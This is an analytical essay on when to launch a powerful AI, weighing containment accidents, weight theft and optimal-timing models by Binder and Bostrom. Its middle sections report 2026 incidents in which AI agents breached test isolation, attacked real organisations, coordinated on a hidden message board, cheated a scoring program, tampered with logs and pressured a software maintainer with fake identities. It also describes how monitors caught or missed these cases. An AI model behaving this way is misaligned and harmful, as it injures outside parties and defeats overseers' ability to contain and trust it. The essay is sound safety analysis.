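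The benefit also depends on how likely each design is to be safe. If each of five AIs is 60% likely to be unsafe, a majority will be unsafe 68% of the time, so the developers would do better to release only one, even if the majority always prevailed. Shared flaws remove much of the benefit too. Five AIs trained by similar methods might all be unsafe, and an unsafe majority could restrain a single safe AI.

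In a more cautious version, the developers run the AIs with little power and ask them which design would be safe to activate fully. Each adviser needs enough honesty and judgement to give a good answer, but its goals don't have to be perfect. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. But advisers with similar training might give the same false answer, and the developers would still have to contain the AIs while consulting them.

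Releasing several designs makes the most sense when the outside danger is extreme. If the hazard were 10% a month, waiting for unanimous approval would carry a 27% risk even for a safe candidate. A developer facing that risk might reasonably launch without agreement, but the choice between one design and several would still depend on whether safe AIs could stop an unsafe one.

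## Accidental activation and theft inside the teams

Joint approval covers only deliberate launches. Another concern in the 2013 comment was that a team might turn on an unsafe AI by accident. *Accidental activation* means that a system acts on the world without authorisation. Activation comes in degrees, so staff can authorise a limited activation and get a larger one, for instance if they approve a sealed test of a system that turns out to have an internet connection.

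Accidental activation can happen in three main ways. In a *mistaken release*, somebody starts or publishes a system that should have stayed off. In an *open test*, the system has more access to the outside world than the testers intended. In a *breakout*, the system gets past a limit the testers set. Theft has a similar effect, because the candidate becomes a third party's system.

### Mistaken releases

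The large incidents of 2026 were all of other kinds, but Anthropic considers a mild form of mistaken release likely enough to guard against. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes controls that the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than it now requires. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a command line.)

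The traditional precaution is to require two people to authorise a release. Suppose each of them would wrongly approve one release in a thousand. If they judge independently, both will be wrong one time in a million. If the second person approves without looking half the time, the figure rises to about one in two thousand. Anthropic had a similar problem when its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks and human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have.

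Requiring two signatures on each public release takes almost no time, but requiring them on every test would take much more because developers run so many. Anthropic's first search for incidents, in July 2026, covered 141,006 test runs. If a second person had spent one minute approving each run, that would have taken about 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A second signature probably wouldn't have prevented the incidents, since staff had authorised those tests and were mistaken about what the tests could reach.

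A team can also keep fewer copies of its candidate, but it has to know where they all are. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI locked down the weights of the family of research models mainly responsible. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using those models was shut down. Six days later, they shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic.

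### Tests with more access than anyone intended

Anthropic began its July search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the exercises. Neither company knew that the models could reach the internet.

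In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

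Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, though a Claude model judging other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

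Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to have mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A properly sealed test would have prevented the harm, and a more cautious model might have as well.

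In a similar case, Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Meta has not confirmed a further claim that the model altered that company's internal environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular and adds OpenAI to the list of developers whose models compromised outsiders during Irregular's tests. Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a sealed environment. At least three developers were therefore exposed to the same contractor's mistake, and correcting it would have protected all three.

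AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises in July 2026, using seven models with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but considered several cases close calls because avoiding harm had depended on somebody being vigilant.

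AISI was checking these models, all built by others, as the participating teams in the 2013 plan would check one another's. Every additional checker is another place where something can go wrong. In the worked example, four participating teams share an accident rate of 0.3% a month, or 0.075% each. If each team also tests the other three candidates, and each extra test adds another 0.075%, the total becomes 1.2% a month. The risk of an unsafe launch over a year then rises from 40% to 46%. Reviewers who come to the developer, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, avoid much of this increase because nobody has to set up another test site.

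Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the testers must confirm this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may be false. The company paused outside hacking tests while it drew up the rules, so it has already lost some testing time.

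Confirming the settings is probably the easiest of these measures. Somebody who didn't build the test can try to reach an outside address from inside it. Anthropic thinks careful validation beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner. The check has to be repeated whenever the environment changes, but it takes far less effort than reading the transcripts afterwards.

Running fewer tests would also help, but by less than the raw count of bad runs implies. Six bad runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, which would give a 35% chance of at least one in the next 10,000 runs. But four of the six had the same cause, a fictional company with a real company's name. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents and lowers the chance to 19%, and halving the number of runs would reduce it to 10%. However, a team learns less from fewer runs and may miss rare misbehaviour.

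### Systems that get past their limits

OpenAI's agents got past limits the company had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Other agents found the notes, and the service became a message board for agents that the researchers had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them had also reached the internet.

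People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May one team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not see their significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. OpenAI's assigned on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

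Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. About 1,200 agents used the board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

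*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on a test within four hours of work, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheat. OpenAI found that the extra work gained them nothing, because its version of the scoring program didn't include the check the agents were trying to satisfy.

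Impossible tasks seem to have made the misbehavior worse. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of AISI's agents had a faulty prompt that led them to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Testers can reduce this problem by removing broken tasks and giving the system a way to quit.

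Two details of the Hugging Face case are particularly worrying for teams that plan a long examination. The research model mainly responsible had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks the training reinforced its habit of probing for ways around its limits. An unnoticed accident can therefore make the candidate more dangerous. The records may also be unreliable. The agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to deceive the scoring program, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

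Agents can also leave behind material that makes later accidents more likely. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model used what earlier agents had left in the shared service to regain administrator access. At AISI, later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. Treating each run as a separate chance of an accident would leave out this added risk.

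OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation of its research systems. It now requires untrusted model code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. It was still putting some of these changes in place when it described them on 26 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run again got around the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent was looking for the person who wrote a certain blog post, and found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. After a trial question worked, it sent 18 more.

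The September incident did far less harm than the one in July, but it tested OpenAI's new stopping rule. Under the rule, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The run failed to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. AISI did better in July, when it ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. A stopping rule causes little disruption when the alarms are accurate, but each false alarm interrupts the checking.

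Automatic monitors can raise the alarm sooner. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The estimate is probably too favourable, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from that incident. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another type, which reviews the reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation.

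The safeguards companies put on their public products also work fairly well here. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the hacking test with the instructions and tools from its coding product, and the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its usual level. But testers deliberately leave such safeguards off to learn what the model could do without them. A team could run the tests without safeguards only at its best-isolated site and keep the safeguards on for the rest of the examination.

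### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident in 2026 | Stage | Main cause | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Test before release | Internet access left open by mistake | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three later incidents | Tests before release | Internet access left open by mistake | About three months for the earliest |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Test by a contractor | Internet access left open by mistake | Unclear |
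| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Test by an outside evaluator | Deliberate internet access, with no monitoring built for the test | Three days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Internal test, after similar behaviour in training | Agents got past the isolation | Eight days after the first break-in |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training run | Agent found a gap in the network controls | An alert, then about two and a half hours to stop the run |

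The discovery times differ partly because some organisations were watching the tests or their networks and others only looked back later. Anthropic found its first three incidents because another company's disclosure prompted a search, and its fourth because METR needed transcripts. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

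A delay of months would matter less if the only harm were to a database entry that somebody could restore. When a system could cause a catastrophe, a team that reads the records three months later can use what it learns to improve the next test, but it is too late to contain the accident.

### From incidents to a monthly hazard

The cases show that waiting carries some risk if a team examines its candidate by running it. Almost all the incidents happened in tests meant to find out how dangerous a system was. A team that left its candidate off would avoid this kind of accident but learn very little during the wait.

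However, nobody can estimate a monthly hazard from these cases. None was a catastrophe, and which incidents are known depends on who searched and how well. The rates also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's July search, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. At AISI, one run in 12 included unsanctioned actions. These rates are hardly comparable, because the two organisations counted different things and AISI had given its agents open internet access.

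The count can still serve as a rough check on an estimate of the accident hazard. Anthropic's four incidents, OpenAI's two, Meta's and AISI's add up to at least eight in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly one a month. If waiting teams had accidents about as often, the worked example's accident hazard of 0.3% a month would imply that about one accident in 300 would activate a system that caused a catastrophe. Somebody who thought one in 30 was more realistic would put the hazard at 3% a month, more than the two outside teams contributed at the start of that example.

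The estimate may be too high, because developers have tightened their tests since July and teams that had agreed to wait would presumably be more careful than teams preparing a commercial release. In simulations of the Mythos 5 case, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The estimate may also be too low, because an actual candidate might be much better at finding gaps than any of the systems in the table.

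### The comparison with pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that work on dangerous germs have a longer record of accidents. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby counted four infections among workers at American high-containment laboratories in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. A second set of records showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per hundred person-years of full-time work.

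Small rates like these add up over time, as the hazard does during a waiting window. Ten laboratories operating for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the infection rate by the chance that an infection would spread widely to estimate a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year for the most dangerous flu research.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did research of this kind, replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk many orders of magnitude lower. The disagreement was largely about whether records from ordinary high-containment laboratories applied to an unusually careful one. An AI developer could make the same objection to the count of AI incidents. Better precautions would deserve some credit, but the developer would need evidence that they work, and the absence of a catastrophe so far would be weak evidence.

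Smallpox shows why reducing the number of sites helps and why it is hard to do completely. In 1978, after the disease had disappeared in the wild, Janet Parker caught it at the University of Birmingham's medical school, which had a smallpox laboratory, and died. Countries later destroyed their stocks or moved them to two approved laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and some of it was still alive. OpenAI took six days to find its stray research model, but it was searching for one, whereas the scientists found the vials by chance.

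AI agents differ from laboratory viruses in several ways that weaken the comparison. An agent with a task to finish may try one exit after another, which a virus does not do, so a barrier that rarely fails by chance could fail quickly against an agent. A developer can run more than a thousand agents at once, so the number of opportunities for an accident in a month varies much more at an AI company than at a laboratory. Each new AI system can also do things that the last one couldn't, whereas a smallpox sample in 1978 was much the same as one in 1968. The accident record from older AI systems may therefore understate the danger from the newest.

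### Theft of a candidate

Switching a candidate off prevents accidents in testing but not theft, because the weights can still be copied. A theft also cancels the team's lead. In the earlier example of a six-month lead and a twelve-month wait, the cumulative risk was 19%. If a thief steals the candidate after two months and has a 1% monthly chance of launching it in an unsafe form, the risk rises to 27%. If the thief passes the weights on to nine other groups, each equally likely to launch, it rises to 70%. The original team may continue its checks throughout, since copying the weights leaves its own copy in place.

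Someone with legitimate access to an AI can steal it. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The same could happen if participating teams sent one another their candidate AIs for checking.

Discussions of protection usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identify 38 ways to attack a developer and define five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 those hackers' highest-priority operations. Among other measures, they recommend keeping all copies of the weights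 on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

Developers have adopted some of these measures. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI moved the research models from the July incident into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It is also tightening access to weights in general. Outsiders could not assign either company a RAND level from these improvements alone.

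Starting in April, before the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It was responding partly to the new danger that its own models might break out of its systems or that someone might use AI agents to break in. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. The two dangers can overlap, because a system under test that gained such access could open a way in for a thief.

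Two-person authorisation is more useful for copying weights than for test runs, since staff should rarely need to copy a complete set. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights, along with limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems. The speed limit works because the weights are very large. If a model took up a terabyte and a thief could send out only a gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm, the theft would take about six weeks. The team would have time to notice, but during a twelve-month wait the thief would also have time to try again.

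Such a limit is also weaker if a thief can compress the weights or find another way to get them out, and it doesn't stop somebody from walking away with a disk. Keeping the weights offline between tests would further reduce the opportunities for theft, but it would delay each new round of tests while authorised people brought the system back.

### The cost of tighter isolation

A precaution can raise the total risk if it slows the checks. In the worked example, a six-month wait with no lead has a cumulative risk of 18%. If tighter isolation halves the accident rate but makes the checks take seven months, the risk rises to 21%. Halving the accident rate would justify a delay of only about a week, because by then outsiders pose a much greater danger than accidents.

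A team with a six-month lead has time to be more careful. Halving the accident rate would let it check its candidate for six months with the same total risk of an accident as three months at the original rate. Strict isolation therefore makes the most sense early in the wait, when the team still has its lead and knows least about its candidate.

Accidents also lengthen the window, because people have to find out what happened. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. If an eight-week investigation lengthened the six-month wait in the example, the risk would rise from 18% to 25%. The teams could continue some checks during the investigation, but probably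 not the ones that caused the accident.

Building new safeguards also takes time and staff that might have gone into the examination. In August, OpenAI slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs to speed up its work on monitoring and security. If a company already had a candidate, the same work would lengthen the waiting window, unless the company had the safeguards ready beforehand.

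Isolation can also make the checks less informative. AISI allowed internet access to learn what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. During limited internal use of a model, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. If the model had stayed in a sealed test site, the company might have approved it without discovering the problem.

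A team can reduce the conflict by loosening the isolation in stages. It might start with a sealed copy of part of the internet, then allow a few approved outside addresses, and give the candidate real tasks only after it has behaved well in both. This takes longer than opening everything on the first day, but each stage can expose a fault before the candidate can do much damage. The method works less well if the candidate can tell the stages apart. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. A system that made the opposite mistake could behave impeccably in a simulation because it believed the simulation was real.

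## When further waiting stops paying

Each month of checking can make a candidate safer, but it also gives someone else another month to launch an unsafe system. The checks may find serious faults every week at first and almost nothing later, while the risk of an unsafe launch stays as high as ever. The best launch date falls somewhere between these two stages, and a small model shows what it depends on.

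### A rule for the launch date

In Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, a team can launch its system at any time. If the system is safe, humanity flourishes and the hazard disappears (a generous assumption). If it is unsafe, everyone dies. The team wants only to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

A good outcome requires that nobody launches an unsafe system during the wait and that the candidate turns out to be safe. If r is the transition risk on launch day, and H is the hazard summed over the wait, then

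chance of success = exp(−H) × (1 − r)

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ per month and further work shrinks r at a steady rate δ. Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk by δ × r per month. It costs λ × (1 − r) per month, because a rival's unsafe launch makes a difference only if the candidate would have worked. The team should wait while the gain is larger than the cost and launch when they are equal, which happens at

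r = λ/(λ + δ)

In Binder's example, humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and the transition risk, r, falls by 10% a year. The best moment to launch is when r = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble.

The rule doesn't depend on the candidate's starting risk. A team with a more dangerous candidate should wait longer, but launch at the same level of risk. If the work has stopped making the candidate safer, δ is zero and, under the rule, the team should launch at once, however dangerous the candidate is. This extreme result follows from the assumption that the hazard never goes away. A constant hazard eventually produces a catastrophe, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. A real team in that position could try to lower the hazard instead.

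The rule also covers only the next short step. If a team expects a breakthrough in six months that would halve the risk, it may be right to wait even though next month's work alone will not justify the delay.

### Waiting with rivals nearby

Binder's hazard covers every cause of extinction, but the same rule works if λ is the monthly chance that somebody else activates an unsafe system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candidate starts with a transition risk of 40%, which falls at a rate of 10% a month.

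| Hazard per month | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37 months | 1% | 95% |
| 1% | 15 months | 9% | 78% |
| 2.3% | 8 months | 19% | 68% |
| 5% | 2 months | 33% | 61% |
| 6.7% or more | None | 40% | 60% |

At 5% a month, the team does barely better than if it had launched on the first day. At 1% a month it does much better, but it still has a 22% chance of failing, with about 14 points from launches by others during the wait and 8 from the candidate itself.

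Suppose a containment measure lowers the hazard from 5% a month to 1%. If the team still launches after two months, its chance of success rises only from 61% to 65%. If it keeps working until month 15, the chance rises to 78%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the extra time the team spends making its candidate safer.

If the hazard is 1% a month, the exact launch date makes little difference. Launching in month 8 or month 24 gives a 76% chance of success, two points below the best. Misjudging the hazard matters more. A team that waits 15 months because it thinks the hazard is 1%, when it is 5%, has a 43% chance of success instead of 61%. A team that assumes 5% when the hazard is 1% lowers its chance from 78% to 65%.

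If outside teams keep arriving, the rule still applies, using the current hazard. In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 2.3% a month and rises as a new team becomes capable every three months. The best wait is then four months instead of eight, with a 27% transition risk at launch and a 65% chance of success. A six-month lead would extend the best wait to nearly seven months, about three weeks past the end of the lead, and raise the chance of success to 77%.

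### Bostrom's surgery model

Bostrom reaches a similar rule using ordinary human mortality, rather than the launch of a rival AI, as the background hazard. He assumes that each person now alive has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. He also assumes that after a safe launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as it had less than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

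If an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk, Bostrom's tables put the best wait at 9.4 years when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% a year, and 1.7 years at 90% a year. At 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and very slow progress removes too little to be worth waiting for.

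The formula behind these figures is almost the same as Binder's. Bostrom subtracts the small death rate that remains after a successful launch, which makes little difference. With progress of 10% a year, both formulas give an acceptable risk of about 19%.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Until a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system itself, they can probe it, adjust it and use it to help with the safety work. He expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by diminishing returns as the easier problems run out. One of his schedules looks like this:

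| Period after the system exists | Length | Fall in risk | A 50% risk would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% a year | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% a year | 26% |
| Slow progress | 5 years | 5% a year | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% a year | Slightly lower each year |

On this schedule, Bostrom would launch a system at once if its initial risk is 1%, and pause for 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. If the decision-maker could also choose how fast to develop the system, he would often speed up the earlier stage to reach the burst sooner, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

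### Letting the tests decide

A team with a real candidate wouldn't know whether the system's risk was 5% or 50%. In Bostrom's last model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The team tests the system each time its work has removed another fifth of the risk. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk fails one test in ten.

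Before the test that follows the first reduction, the team's average estimate of the risk is 40%. The estimate drops to 24% if the candidate passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The team follows a policy of launching or continuing to work depending on the results so far, rather than choosing a launch date in advance.

Tests can change the average wait in either direction. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The policy with tests is better overall in both cases. Bostrom adds that the tests are worth much less if the people in charge are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

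These tests are crude, but a candidate can't fake its results, as it might in real tests. A candidate that behaves well only while being examined would pass every real test. The team would become more confident with each pass and launch sooner, when it should have waited.

### What rivals would do to Bostrom's figures

A 1 in 40 yearly risk of death is about 0.2% a month. If rivals add a 1% monthly chance of launching an AI that kills everyone, the total risk for a person now alive rises almost sixfold, from 2.5% to 14.5% a year. Even a doubling of mortality, which Bostrom considers, cuts the pause for a 20% risk in the schedule above from 1.3 years to between six and seven months.

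In his simpler model with steady progress, the best wait for a system with a 50% initial risk and progress of 10% a year falls from 9.4 years to zero. If the risk halves each year, the best wait falls from 3.9 years to about 1.5 years.

The best wait is shorter still if fast progress ends early. Bostrom's very fast phase reduces the risk by about 10% a month, as in the rival example, but lasts only 3.6 months. If the candidate with a 40% risk followed his schedule and the hazard were 1% a month, the team should launch at the end of that phase, with a 28% transition risk and a 70% chance of success. The earlier figures of 15 months and 78% depend on the fast progress continuing for more than a year.

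### Who counts, and who agreed

The most common complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it considers only people now alive. Bostrom became known for arguing that human extinction would be especially bad because it would prevent future generations from existing. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, had already noted that concern for people now alive favours speed, so the conclusion isn't new, though it was surprising that he devoted a whole paper to it.

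In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. One commenter still objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had planned a second analysis, of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but says he may never write it.

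This disagreement matters a lot if there are no rivals. For the candidate with a 40% risk that falls at 10% a month, somebody who cares only about humanity's survival and accepts Binder's 0.1% a year for other dangers would wait about 62 months. Somebody who cares about the lives of present people and uses Bostrom's 2.5% a year would wait about 30. If rivals add 1% a month to both hazards, the best waits are 15 and 13 months. In a close race, people with very different views about future generations should therefore want to launch at nearly the same time.

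Other dangers also affect the choice for someone who cares about survival. *Differential technological development some early thinking* describes a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. In that model, faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because people would spend less time vulnerable to the other risks. The result depends on the participants' guesses, but it shows that rival AI developers are not the only background hazard.

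Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's focus on present people reckless and thinks Bostrom's paper misrepresents what they want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question rather than say 95%, or even 1%. He is especially angry that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority, but not of everyone on Earth, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

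Bostrom would launch immediately at a 95% risk, but only if safety work makes no progress at all, so that waiting could never help. On LessWrong, he partly answered a similar complaint about consent, writing that a surgical patient makes the final decision but somebody can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. This justifies doing the analysis, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on it. In the rival example, a team following the rule would accept a 9% or even a 33% chance of killing everyone, though nobody has asked the billions of people at risk.

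Asking people during the waiting window what level of risk they would accept would prolong the wait, and a six-month delay at 1% a month adds almost 6% to the cumulative risk. Governments could instead ask before any candidate exists, and use the answer to set a limit that the stopping rule may not exceed.

Häggström also objects to what he calls a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom answer any attack on the recommendations by saying that they are only what follows from one standpoint. Bostrom does state that the paper supports no particular policy, but he also condenses it into a nautical slogan, which policymakers are more likely to remember than the caveat.

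Another commentary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, adds that the paper ignores outcomes worse than extinction. Binder's model leaves them out too. Including them changes the best date if a nearly safe candidate is more likely to fail in a horrible way than a plainly unsafe one, but not if a rival's unsafe system is just as likely to produce them as the team's own. If success is worth 1, a catastrophe caused by a rival 0, and a failure of the candidate −1, then with a hazard of 1% a month, the acceptable transition risk falls from 9% to 4.5% and the best wait rises from 15 months to about 22.

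### Does waiting make the candidate safer?

Every result so far depends on how fast the transition risk falls, and nobody has measured this for a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Bostrom's recommended pauses depend heavily on the rate he assumes. In his schedule, the risk falls more slowly after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the pauses very often end at exactly one of these points. His results support ending the wait when progress slows, but they don't predict when that will happen.

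In the rival example with a 1% monthly hazard, a team whose work reduces the risk at a rate of 10% a month should wait 15 months, but if the rate is only 1% a month, it should launch immediately. Two teams could therefore agree about the hazard and the current risk but give opposite advice because they disagree about how much the next year's research will reduce the risk.

A team can measure how often its candidate misbehaves in tests, but that rate can fall without r falling, because the remaining faults may be ones nobody knows how to look for. The work can also make things worse, as OpenAI thinks its leaky training runs did. A team that doesn't notice such a problem will wrongly believe it is getting closer to a safe launch date.

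The assumption fails most clearly if no extra work gets done in the extra months. Staff might spend them on commercial products, or the reviewers might have run out of useful tests. A team that can't say what it expects to learn in the next month has little reason to wait rather than launch, except that it might still find ways to lower the hazard.

If a pause is most useful at the very end of development, somebody has to recognise the end when it comes. Jack Clark of Anthropic raises this practical worry in *Import AI 445*, writing that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, since grabbing too early and too late both go badly. Bostrom accepts part of the point. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. When the hazard is low, launching several months early or late does little harm. At 5% a month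 the comparison is fairer, since the best date is only two months away and a team could easily spend longer than that deciding whether it had a candidate at all.

### The best date for one team

A single team's best launch date is usually earlier than the best date for everyone. Binder explains that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and many events could destroy a government without destroying humanity. Suppose a government puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, while the chance of human extinction is 0.1% a year. If safety work reduces the transition risk by 10% a year, the government will launch when that risk falls to 9%, though humanity would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 1%.

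Binder concludes that sharing safety techniques could raise the danger, but this is true only if something would otherwise have stopped the government from launching. If researchers share a technique that lowers the transition risk from 12% to 8%, the government will launch now. Without the technique, the risk would still have fallen to 9% in less than three years, and the government would have launched then, at a slightly higher risk. The technique does harm if that time would have been enough to negotiate an agreement to wait.

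Rivalry between developers widens the gap, because a team that wants to win also fears its rivals' safe launches. Suppose others launch unsafe systems at 1% a month and safe ones at 4% a month. For the world, a rival's safe launch is a success. For the team it is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If μ is the monthly rate of safe launches by rivals, waiting has the extra effect μ × (r − e), because the team's own gamble, worth 1 − r, may give way to a rival's success, worth 1 − e. The stopping rule becomes

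r = (λ + eμ)/(λ + μ + δ)

| Enmity e | Team's best wait | Transition risk at launch | World's chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 7% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 7 months | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 months | 33% | 68% |

A team with no enmity waits longer than in the original example, because someone else may well solve the problem first. With full enmity, a team acts as if the entire 5% were a danger. Its haste does the most harm when its rivals are mostly safe, because it is then risking everyone's lives mainly to avoid coming second.

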